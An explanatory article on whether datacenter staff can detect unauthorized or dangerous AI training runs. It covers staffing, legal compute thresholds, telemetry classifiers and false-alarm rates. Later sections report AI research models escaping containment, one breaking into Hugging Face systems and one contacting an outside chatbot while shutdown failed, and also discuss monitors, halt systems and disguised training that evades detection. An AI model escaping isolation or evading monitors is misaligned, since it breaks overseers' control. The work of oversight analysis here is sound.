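# Datacenter and infrastructure staff as a human check on AI training

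## Who runs a training cluster and what oversight would ask of them

Infrastructure staff are the employees and contractors who build, maintain, schedule, secure, sell or bill for the large computer installations on which companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some researchers who study the enforcement of AI rules see these workers as a possible human check, because they might notice and report a company or state that trained a model against the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, counts whistleblowing by staff among six ways to verify that states keep an agreement on AI. The idea is based on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Direct evidence from AI datacenters is scarce, so the arguments for and against the idea rely heavily on evidence from other fields.

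A training run is one continuous job that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. An unauthorized run breaks a rule in force, such as a law, a license, a treaty, a contract or a company's own approval requirements. A dangerous run is likely to cause serious harm, whether or not any rule forbids it.

### What a training cluster is

A training cluster is a large set of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together on a single job. The chips sit in servers, which fill racks joined by a very fast network. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes one such site, Fairwater in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which has three buildings on 315 acres, with 72 GPUs to a rack and hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. During training, the model reads data in small units called tokens, predicts the next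 one, checks the prediction against the right answer and adjusts its weights. The cluster repeats this cycle trillions of times, and the chips have to share their results throughout. If the network or the data storage falls behind, the whole job slows down. Fairwater's storage systems are five football fields long, and 172 20-foot fans chill the water that carries heat away from the chips.

The same machines can do other work, such as scientific computing or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Engineers call any job on a cluster a workload.

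Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Baker and colleagues prefer to track compute rather than electricity or algorithms, because AI chips have narrower uses and a large physical footprint. Large clusters are visible enough that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, follows the construction of OpenAI's Stargate datacenters from satellite images. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although the underlying data miss some owners.

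An overseer who wants to know about large training runs therefore has only a few companies to ask. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and be the first to detect violations. A compute provider is an organization that operates AI chips, whether it rents them out or uses them itself. A tenant is a customer that runs its own workloads on a provider's machines. A provider's knowledge of a workload, however, is spread across its records and many people with quite different jobs.

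### Who does what, and for whom

Construction crews are the first workers on site. A fact sheet from Microsoft (2025) lists electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, carpenters, steel workers, concrete workers and earth movers at its Wisconsin sites. Such crews generally work for contractors and subcontractors, and many belong to unions. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union told the Associated Press that it has members on over 90% of US datacenter projects (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Crews learn how much power and cooling a building will have. Most leave before the building is in full use, but construction and operation can overlap. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's workloads were already running in one building while crews were still putting up seven others, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025).

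Facility technicians and engineers keep the finished building running. *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025), a glossary from the datacenter operator Equinix, describes the critical facilities engineer as responsible for the electrical and mechanical systems, heating and cooling, and security systems. These workers are employed by the operator or a maintenance contractor. They read much of the site's telemetry (routine machine readings such as power and temperature) and can see when a hall is under heavy load.

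Hardware technicians install servers and replace failed chips, drives and cables. At Abilene they work for Oracle, which operates the machines. Oracle had at least 35 openings for technicians during the buildout, according to the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics. A technician can do this job without learning what the software on a server is for.

Network engineers look after the links between chips, racks and buildings, usually for the compute provider. Their monitoring tools show how much data moves and where, and they have to plan for the heavy, regular traffic between chips during training.

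Cluster schedulers and reliability engineers work most closely with the workload. Schedulers decide, largely through software, which job gets which chips and for how long. Reliability engineers restart or repair jobs when hardware fails. They may work for the compute provider, for the AI developer, or in two teams that talk daily. Many never need to enter the datacenter.

Security staff include guards, who know who enters the site, and cybersecurity specialists, who watch for intruders on the network. Microsoft's list for Wisconsin includes "security contractors", so even the guards may have a different employer from the staff inside.

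Sales, billing and compliance staff work for the provider, usually in an office far from the machines. They negotiate the contract, send the invoice and check who the customer is. They may know the customer's name and how much compute it bought, but nothing about the model.

### How many people there are

Building a site takes far more people than running it. At Fairwater, nearly 10,000 construction workers worked on the site over two years, and nearly 550 full-time employees supported the first facility in June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). The company expects about 800 once a second facility next door is fully operational. In an earlier fact sheet, it projected about 500 "full-time employees and contractors" for the first datacenter, so the 550 may include contractors.

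The numbers for Abilene are less settled. According to Oracle's fact sheet, more than 6,400 construction workers were on site every day in September 2025. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a TIME investigation by Chow (2026), reports Oracle's statement that some 8,000 people had worked there by June 2026. Oracle projected nearly 1,700 lasting jobs, including those at a nearby expansion, whereas the trade outlet Construction Owners gives about 300 for the facility. Both figures are forecasts, and Oracle had an interest in a large one. The lower figure is closer to what Meta expects in El Paso, Texas, where *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction and a little over 300 afterwards.

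Ordinary datacenters employ even fewer people for their size. Industry representatives told Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them on contract. At that ratio, Fairwater, with 1.2 million square feet, would have about 240 workers, less than half its actual number. A large AI site therefore seems to have hundreds of permanent workers, but they include guards and maintenance workers as well as the few who handle workloads.

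### Three settings

Who might notice a run, and whom they would have to report, depends on who owns the machines and who uses them.

Most developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, train on chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In Abilene, for example, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle operates it and OpenAI uses it. An Oracle engineer who raised a concern would be reporting a customer, which is easier in one way than reporting an employer, but that customer can matter enormously to the business. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $53 billion for a single site near Abilene where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Providers also normally have no access to a customer's code and data.

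Other companies train on their own machines. Google, for example, divides its compute among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. Infrastructure staff in such a company may have better access to internal plans and to the researchers, but to report a problem they would have to report their own employer. Heim and colleagues worry that a company might try to escape rules written for cloud customers by labelling its use internal. The same staff can work in both settings, since Microsoft's AI datacenters serve both OpenAI and Microsoft's own models.

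In a state project, the government orders or protects the run. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against an outside verifier on their government's orders. A worker would then have to report the government, probably to a foreign or international body. The government could also pick staff for loyalty and keep them under surveillance.

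Hardware could also provide a check. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or a device attached to it, that records, proves or limits how the chip is used. Baker and colleagues judge that such mechanisms need substantial research before states could rely on them, whereas whistleblower programs need no new technology.

### The argument for a human check

The case for relying on infrastructure staff has five premises:

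1. A large training run needs many people.
2. Some of them can observe it.
3. They can tell that it breaks a rule or is dangerous.
4. At least one of them reports it.
5. The report reaches a body able to act.

If any one of these is false for a given run, the check fails for that run.

Published lists of contributors suggest that building large models takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the datacenters. OpenAI, for example, thanked Microsoft's cloud division for its infrastructure work but apparently did not name the staff. However, the lists include everyone who helped make the product, even people who had little to do with the training run. A violator could use a small, vetted group, and a smaller one as AI takes over engineering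 work. And an existing cluster already has several hundred people keeping it running, so one more run may not require anyone new.

A run of this size is probably observable. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is used, and Heim and colleagues think this is likely enough for providers to develop ways to recognize large-scale training and measure the compute it uses. But a person may never look at the data. A violator can also compartmentalize the work so that each person knows only a small part of it. Distance can have the same effect. Microsoft is linking its AI datacenters so that a single training job can run across several regions, and technicians in Wisconsin would then see only their share of it.

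Recognizing a forbidden or dangerous run is harder than recognizing a large one, and for infrastructure staff this is probably the weakest part of the argument. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Two runs could look identical from the machine hall even if only one is licensed. Baker and colleagues offer the best answer, which is to give staff declarations to compare with what they know. A declaration is a statement of how a cluster's operator or user has used it, made so that others can check it. A technician who has never heard of a violation may still know that a hall declared idle ran at full load all spring. Making this comparison takes much less legal and scientific judgment, but declarations must exist and staff must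 be able to see the relevant parts.

Only one person needs to report a problem, so the number of people who could report it matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who understands what is going on has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 95% for 300 people and about 10% for ten. The people who understand may be a small fraction of the staff. Independence is also a generous assumption, because the same employer or the same fear can keep a whole crew quiet.

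The only evidence from AI infrastructure itself concerns a related matter, workplace safety. Two electricians at Abilene described poor conditions to Chow despite having signed non-disclosure agreements, so such agreements do not silence everyone, though the two asked for anonymity because of them. One also said that undocumented workers there were too scared to speak out about anything; Crusoe replied that it hires only people with authorization to work. But the electricians were complaining about heat and dirt they had felt themselves, whereas a suspicious workload hurts nobody in the building. A truck driver who is suing two contractors over a head injury at Abilene told Chow that he does not spend much time thinking about what goes on in the datacenters. Workers' need for the jobs also discourages them from objecting. Levy describes building trades unions as allies of the technology companies,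 and the president of the plumbers' union told him that the datacenters would go up even if its members refused to build them.

A report can still come in time, since frontier development usually takes months, and where the developer is a tenant, the provider can cut off its access to the chips. But Baker and colleagues distinguish detection from enforcement, because someone still has to penalize or stop the violator once a violation is known. In a state project, the authority with power over the site is the one under suspicion. Even a long-established regulator may achieve little. After an excavator pinned a worker at Abilene and broke both his legs, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined the contractor $5,674. The contractor contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew both the citation and the fine in a settlement.

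## What makes a training run unauthorized or dangerous

A worker can report a run as unauthorized only if some rule forbids it, and as of December 2026 few rules do. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws specifically for large AI models. These laws put duties on the developer, but none requires a permit for a training run. A company that publishes and files the right documents can train a model its own engineers fear without breaking these laws.

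### Where a rule can come from

The same run can satisfy one rule and break another, so the word "unauthorized" means little until someone names the rule.

The main American statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results). According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law applies to a developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of" such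 a model, and imposes extra duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. These include publishing and following a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law also requires critical incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But SB 53 leaves out many of the stricter requirements of SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the omitted requirements include safety measures that applied before training.

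New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a run completed before then cannot violate it. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but need not wait for a reply before continuing.

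In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 began requiring developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). The government rescinded the order in January 2025, and no single federal law has replaced it. A bill described in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) would make companies report behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight, but Congress has not passed it.

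The United States already requires an export license for shipments of advanced AI chips to certain countries, and the license can limit where the chips go and who uses them. A training run on smuggled chips is unauthorized at any size. Contracts between compute providers and tenants can also set limits, such as a cap on the number of chips or a ban on certain uses. These documents are private, so a technician is unlikely to know their terms.

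Companies' own rules may be the most relevant for now, because they can apply to a single run. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. OpenAI went further in August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required its strictest security for all work on a coming model, Astra, and kept many Astra workloads paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. An engineer who restarted one of the paused training jobs on the old setup would have launched an unauthorized run, even if it used only a few chips.

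No treaty limits AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

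### How large a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is

Staff cannot see operations, but they can count chips and days. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

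989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.42 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per chip per day

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.42 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Spread over 90 days, this comes to about 32,500 chips. The same calculation gives the size of a run at the other thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Consequence above the threshold | H100s needed for 90 days |
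|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force | Duties to publish and report | 32,500 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | From January 1, 2027 | Duties to publish and report | 32,500 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Rescinded | Report to federal government | 32,500 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force | Notification and risk management | 3,250 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | Proposed | Ban | 325 |
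| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> | Proposed | Approval and monitoring | 3 |

These figures are rough. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 43,300 chips at 30% utilization and about 26,000 at 50%. The H100's top speed roughly doubles in an 8-bit format, so the run would need half as many chips. A larger site would also finish sooner. One on the scale of Fairwater, with 200,000 chips as fast as the H100, would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 15 days.

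The arithmetic is most useful for ruling out runs that are too large for the hardware. A hall with 2,000 H100s cannot perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, even at the chips' full rated speed. The arithmetic can also expose a false declaration, such as when a developer declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations but has kept 30,000 chips busy with it for three months.

A count of chip-days is much less useful for showing that a run is illegal. The same chip-days could have gone to inference, which the thresholds do not count. California's total also includes every stage of a model's training, and those stages may take place at different sites. A thousand H100s add about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month. That is only about 1% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, but it would push a model already at 99% over it, and the technicians on that job would have no way of knowing. Once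 a model is over the threshold, legality depends on whether the developer has published and reported what it should, which nobody can determine from power use.

Under the draft treaty, compute alone could make a training run illegal, because any run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be banned. An observer in the hall could not realistically spot a run crossing the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, since three chips could reach it in about three months. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues propose counting hardware instead, so that nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to pass 10<sup>22</sup> operations but five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A technician could apply the 16-chip rule with a list of registered sites, without knowing what the chips were doing.

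### Why danger is a different question

The danger of a training run depends on what the model can do and how it behaves. More compute tends to produce more capable models, but the relation is loose. Scher and colleagues chose a low compute threshold because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at a given scale more capable each year, so a threshold that was safe when set would later be too high.

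OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, uses the compute thresholds in the law, but the company's separate policy on severe risks does not depend on them. That policy has a danger level called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra reached that level in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

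OpenAI had to evaluate the model to establish this. The company monitors models during training with detectors that inspect their internal activity at every token they produce, and with automated investigators that examine their actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. Infrastructure staff mostly have telemetry and job records, and a model that has learned to break into computers may draw the same power as one that has learned something harmless.

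Dangerous model behavior can still disrupt the systems that staff maintain. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal software service the model had misused became unstable and went down on July 4, and that the security response began the next day (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Staff who maintain such a service would notice an outage, but services fail for many ordinary reasons. Even a perfect list of training runs would not have included this incident, because it happened during an evaluation.

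### Cases that test the definitions

A run that was apparently approved turned out to be dangerous. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training used a gap in the network's filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

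The run may also have become unauthorized partway through. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, the run continued for about two hours after it should have been paused. Of those teams, only security is part of the infrastructure staff. A technician replacing cables that afternoon would have had no reason to think the run was no longer authorized.

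OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop a run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now takes place without internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt works through the machines that generate the output, so it does not depend on whether a researcher has built a stop function into a program. If the halt system fails, the output stops too. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system tracks every research inference workload, including those that produce a model's attempts at tasks during training. Reinforcement learning cannot continue without those attempts. A run that only trains a model to predict the next token in stored text does not need them, so the system as described may not cover it.

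These changes have not removed the danger. In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Merken and Scarcella explain that American developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, so the law adds little protection in a case like this one.

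Suppose staff at a state supercomputer use it at night to mine cryptocurrency. They are breaking their employer's rules, and a colleague who sees the load has good reason to report them. But mining does not set or change a model's weights, so it is an unauthorized workload, not an unauthorized training run. A reporting channel needs someone to sort the reports, because staff who look for unexplained use of chips will find theft and mining as well as secret training.

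A run that executives approve without the internal review required by company policy is even harder to classify. It is unauthorized by the definition used here because it breaks the company's own approval rules, but the executives who broke those rules may also have the power to waive them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A run that goes ahead after leadership rejects the group's advice is authorized, but one that goes ahead without a required recommendation probably is not. An engineer told to start the job would see an executive's approval in both cases. The lack of a review is also weak evidence that a run is unauthorized, since the group does not necessarily check every decision. If a large developer has promised a review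 in its published framework, skipping it may violate California's SB 53 as well as company policy, and the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### What a technician would need in writing

Most of these difficulties come from asking staff to interpret a rule. A usable standard would settle the interpretation beforehand and consist mainly of a current list of approved jobs, which staff could compare with what is running. The list would give each job's halls, maximum number of chips, start and end dates, and any conditions such as isolation from the internet. Suppose an entry allows job 4471 to use 32,000 chips in halls 2 and 3 from March 1 to May 30. A scheduler who finds it on 40,000 chips on June 10 can tell that it breaks the rule without knowing what the model is for. A facility technician would need only the halls and dates, so most of the list could stay confidential.

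The standard would also have to name who can approve or extend a job and who, if anyone, can waive a review. Otherwise, an executive could settle any doubt about a job by signing off on it. The standard should give the date and source of each rule because the rules change. For example, California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, according to Goodwin.

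Staff need separate instructions for dangerous runs, since a dangerous run may match its entry on the list perfectly. The standard could specify events that staff can notice, such as a connection to the internet from an isolated hall, a monitoring system that someone has switched off or a job that keeps running after an order to stop. It would also have to specify whom to call and how long to wait before calling someone else. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework at the time. Such documentation could supply the conditions for each entry, but someone would have to translate those conditions into things a technician can check.

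If the developer writes the list of jobs and wants to hide a run, it can enter the run as inference or as an approved job of the same size. A technician who compares that entry with the machines may find that everything matches.

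## What operators can observe and how well it identifies training

A developer that lists a training run as inference can still give the right halls, chip count and dates, so exposing the false entry requires finding out what the chips are doing. Infrastructure staff can seldom check this directly because contracts, law and encryption keep them from seeing customers' code and data. They rely on indirect evidence such as deliveries, power use, network traffic, job schedules and invoices. Staff can use it to judge a workload's size well, but its type much less well.

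### What each role can see

Some evidence is available before anyone switches the machines on. Procurement staff know how many chips the company has ordered and what equipment will connect them, and designers know from the floor plans how much power and cooling each hall will get. The network equipment is a clue because small jobs don't need a very fast network. Heim and colleagues think a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. But companies also use large clusters for inference, so such an order only gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

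Facility engineers can observe power and heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling might double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 32,500 chips that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts the whole time, a load that any engineer on the site would notice.

But power is a poor guide to what the chips are computing. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's rate of computation can't easily be deduced from physical measurements. Utilization, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. The energy needed for each operation also depends on the type of arithmetic, the movement of data to and from memory, and the cooling. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Even an engineer with an excellent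 power meter might be left with several possible counts of operations, such as one if the job was training and another if it was inference.

Hardware technicians know which chips are in which racks and how the cables run, so they can check a declared chip count and may notice if someone has moved machines between halls.

Network engineers have better clues to the type of work. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training to show fairly constant chip activity, regular patterns of traffic among the chips, and little traffic to or from the internet. The traffic patterns come from how engineers divide a model among many chips. The network's layout also shows which chips could be working on the same job, because those chips must be able to communicate. These expectations date from 2024 and best fit pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict stored text. In reinforcement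 learning, the model may use tools that connect to the network, so the traffic can look quite different.

Reliability engineers and the staff who schedule jobs on a cluster can see when a job started, how many chips it has and how often it has failed. A job that occupies 30,000 chips for two months and has to restart as a unit when one part fails is probably training, since an inference service can usually lose a server and keep answering requests on the others. But if a tenant rents whole machines and does its own scheduling, the provider's staff see one long reservation, which could contain a single large training run, several small ones or a service for the public.

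Billing staff know what hardware the customer used and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these the hardest of a provider's records for a customer to falsify, and rate doing so as very difficult or impossible. A customer can more easily fake a name, address or location, so providers need separate identity checks. From the chip counts and hours, a billing clerk can rule out training runs too large for the hardware, but only on that provider's machines. If a customer splits a run across several providers, each provider's staff see only part of it.

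Operators can also collect more detailed readings, such as how busy each chip's cores are and how fast data moves through its memory. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial compute providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect technical data of this kind to improve their services. The readings mostly go into monitoring software, and a person may look at them only when something breaks. At a site like Abilene, where different companies develop the campus and operate the machines, the power readings and the job records may belong to different employers.

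### Which violations staff would notice

Baker and colleagues listed the employees who would have information about different violations of an international agreement. They inferred this from the work each violation would require, because there are no real cases to count. For every violation, the list includes the AI researchers and engineers involved, the officials who order or coordinate it, and anyone who works to defeat the technical checks. The infrastructure staff on the list vary a great deal from one violation to another.

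| Violation | Infrastructure and supplier staff who would have information |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known project, such as false test results | None listed |
| An undeclared large workload on a known cluster | Staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| A large cluster that nobody has declared | Construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; cluster designers and installers; finance, procurement and legal staff |

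Infrastructure staff are therefore most useful for detecting a hidden datacenter. The people who pour the concrete, supply the electricity and pay the invoices don't need to understand AI to know that the building exists. But they would also need to know that it should have been declared and was not, and they would have no reason to suspect this unless someone published a register of declared sites.

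Infrastructure staff have almost no way to detect a developer lying about a model's test results. The test uses a little compute whether the model passes or fails, so a technician would see the same machines doing the same work.

An undeclared workload on a known cluster is the hardest case to judge, and a violator may well prefer using an existing cluster to building a secret one. Baker and colleagues name only the staff who oversee or manage the cluster as able to notice this violation, which presumably means schedulers, reliability engineers and their managers. Their list seems a little short, since a facility engineer could also notice a hall drawing full power when it was declared idle, though full power wouldn't look unusual in a hall declared busy with inference.

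One way to find an undeclared workload is to add up the hours that the chips were active and compare the total with the work that the operator declared. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100s. Baker and colleagues say that engineers commonly reach about 50% utilization in training, so the run should need:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3,600 × 0.50) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

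If the meters show 8 million active chip-hours, then 2.4 million are unexplained. At the same utilization, those hours could support a secret second run of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. But the gap could also come from inefficient software, because a developer that reaches only 35% utilization would need all 8 million chip-hours for the declared run.

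Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the utilization that the calculation assumes. A reliability engineer on the job could supplement the meter readings by telling inspectors the run's actual utilization, which the engineer probably knows. This could be much faster, but it depends on the inspector being able to ask and the engineer telling the truth.

### What hides the content

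The provider's contract is the first obstacle for a worker who wants to inspect a suspicious job. According to Heim and colleagues, compute providers do not access customer data without permission unless they must to maintain the cluster or obey the law. Providers also audit which employees accessed customer data, when, and whether they were authorized. An engineer who opened a customer's files out of suspicion would leave a record and probably break the employer's rules.

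Data protection rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict how providers handle personal information, which a customer's training data may well contain. When a government requests data, providers treat business records differently from content. Microsoft, for example, requires a subpoena for data other than content and a warrant for content, or the local equivalents. A warrant generally needs stronger grounds, so an investigator can more easily find out how much compute a customer used than what the customer did with it.

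Encryption protects data in storage or moving across a network. But a machine ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator who controls the machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data private even from the company operating the machine. Nvidia's H100 and datacenter processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and providers increasingly offer it to customers.

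Confidential computing mostly weakens the human check. It removes the only kind of access that could let a suspicious administrator find out what a job really is, although staff can still see how many chips the job uses, for how long, and how much power it draws. The same hardware could also provide better evidence than any administrator has now, because a customer could use it to prove a particular fact about a job, such as that it ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques not yet fully validated in real operation. Someone with authority would also have to demand the proof, since a customer with something to hide will not volunteer it.

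A company that trains on its own machines has no outside customer's privacy to protect, but it does have commercial secrets, and it can restrict access to a project as tightly as any contract would require.

### Telling training from other work

If nobody can look inside a job, operators have to infer its type from telemetry, which is called workload classification. This is possible because training and inference place different demands on a chip. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, while training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount.

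Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a computer program could use such differences. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent datacenter chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing or leaving the chip idle. Once a second they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software provides:

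- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which data entered and left the chip over its connection to the server

Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow a job or reveal its code, weights or data. A more detailed profiling tool other researchers used made jobs take at least 13 times as long, which no provider would accept on a commercial cluster.

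Rahman and Tajdari then trained a random forest, a program that takes a vote among decision trees (here 400), to label each 30-second stretch of readings as training or something else. They tested it only on runs it had not seen. The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. They also left each of the nine GPU models in turn out of the program's training data and tested it on the omitted model. Its accuracy was above 99% for all nine. Deliberately disguising training lowers detection, to between 43% and 87% in the hardest unfamiliar cases.

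This experiment is the best direct evidence that telemetry can identify AI training, and the evidence is strong for ordinary workloads. But the largest machine tested had eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The program detected training spread over several GPUs more reliably than training on one, which is encouraging for larger clusters. The ordinary training runs were mainly supervised learning, fine-tuning and training distributed over several chips. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognize because it mixes training with a great deal of inference, often on separate chips.

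Earlier studies reached similar accuracy. Heim and colleagues describe one set of classifiers that identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used, and others that did about as well on different workloads using power draw alone. They doubt that such results would carry over fully to commercial clusters, where customers use far more varied software and hardware than researchers do. The typical pattern of a training run also changes as developers adopt new methods and chips, so operators would have to keep updating their classifiers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake can lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

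All these results also assume that the readings are genuine. A tenant usually has little control over the provider's meters, but an operator hiding its own run could alter the readings before anyone else saw them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then work only with hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

### Why most alarms would be false

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare violations are. Suppose that customers declare 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and that 10 of these declarations are false. At the rates in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, the classifier would produce:

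- 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 false alarms
- 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 true alarms

Only about 3% of the alarms would be real. In the experiment, more than 97% of the program's alarms were correct, because training made up about 62% of the runs. The program would identify training equally well in the datacenter, but far more of the work it checked would be honestly declared, so more of its alarms would be false. If only one of the 10,000 declarations were false, about 0.3% of the alarms would be real.

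Most jobs are far too small to matter, and staff could reduce false alarms by using billing records to exclude them before running the classifier. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 jobs have enough chips and time for a large training run, and all 10 false declarations are among them. The classifier would then raise about 6 false alarms and 10 true ones. This approach depends on the rules applying only to large runs, as the California and EU thresholds do.

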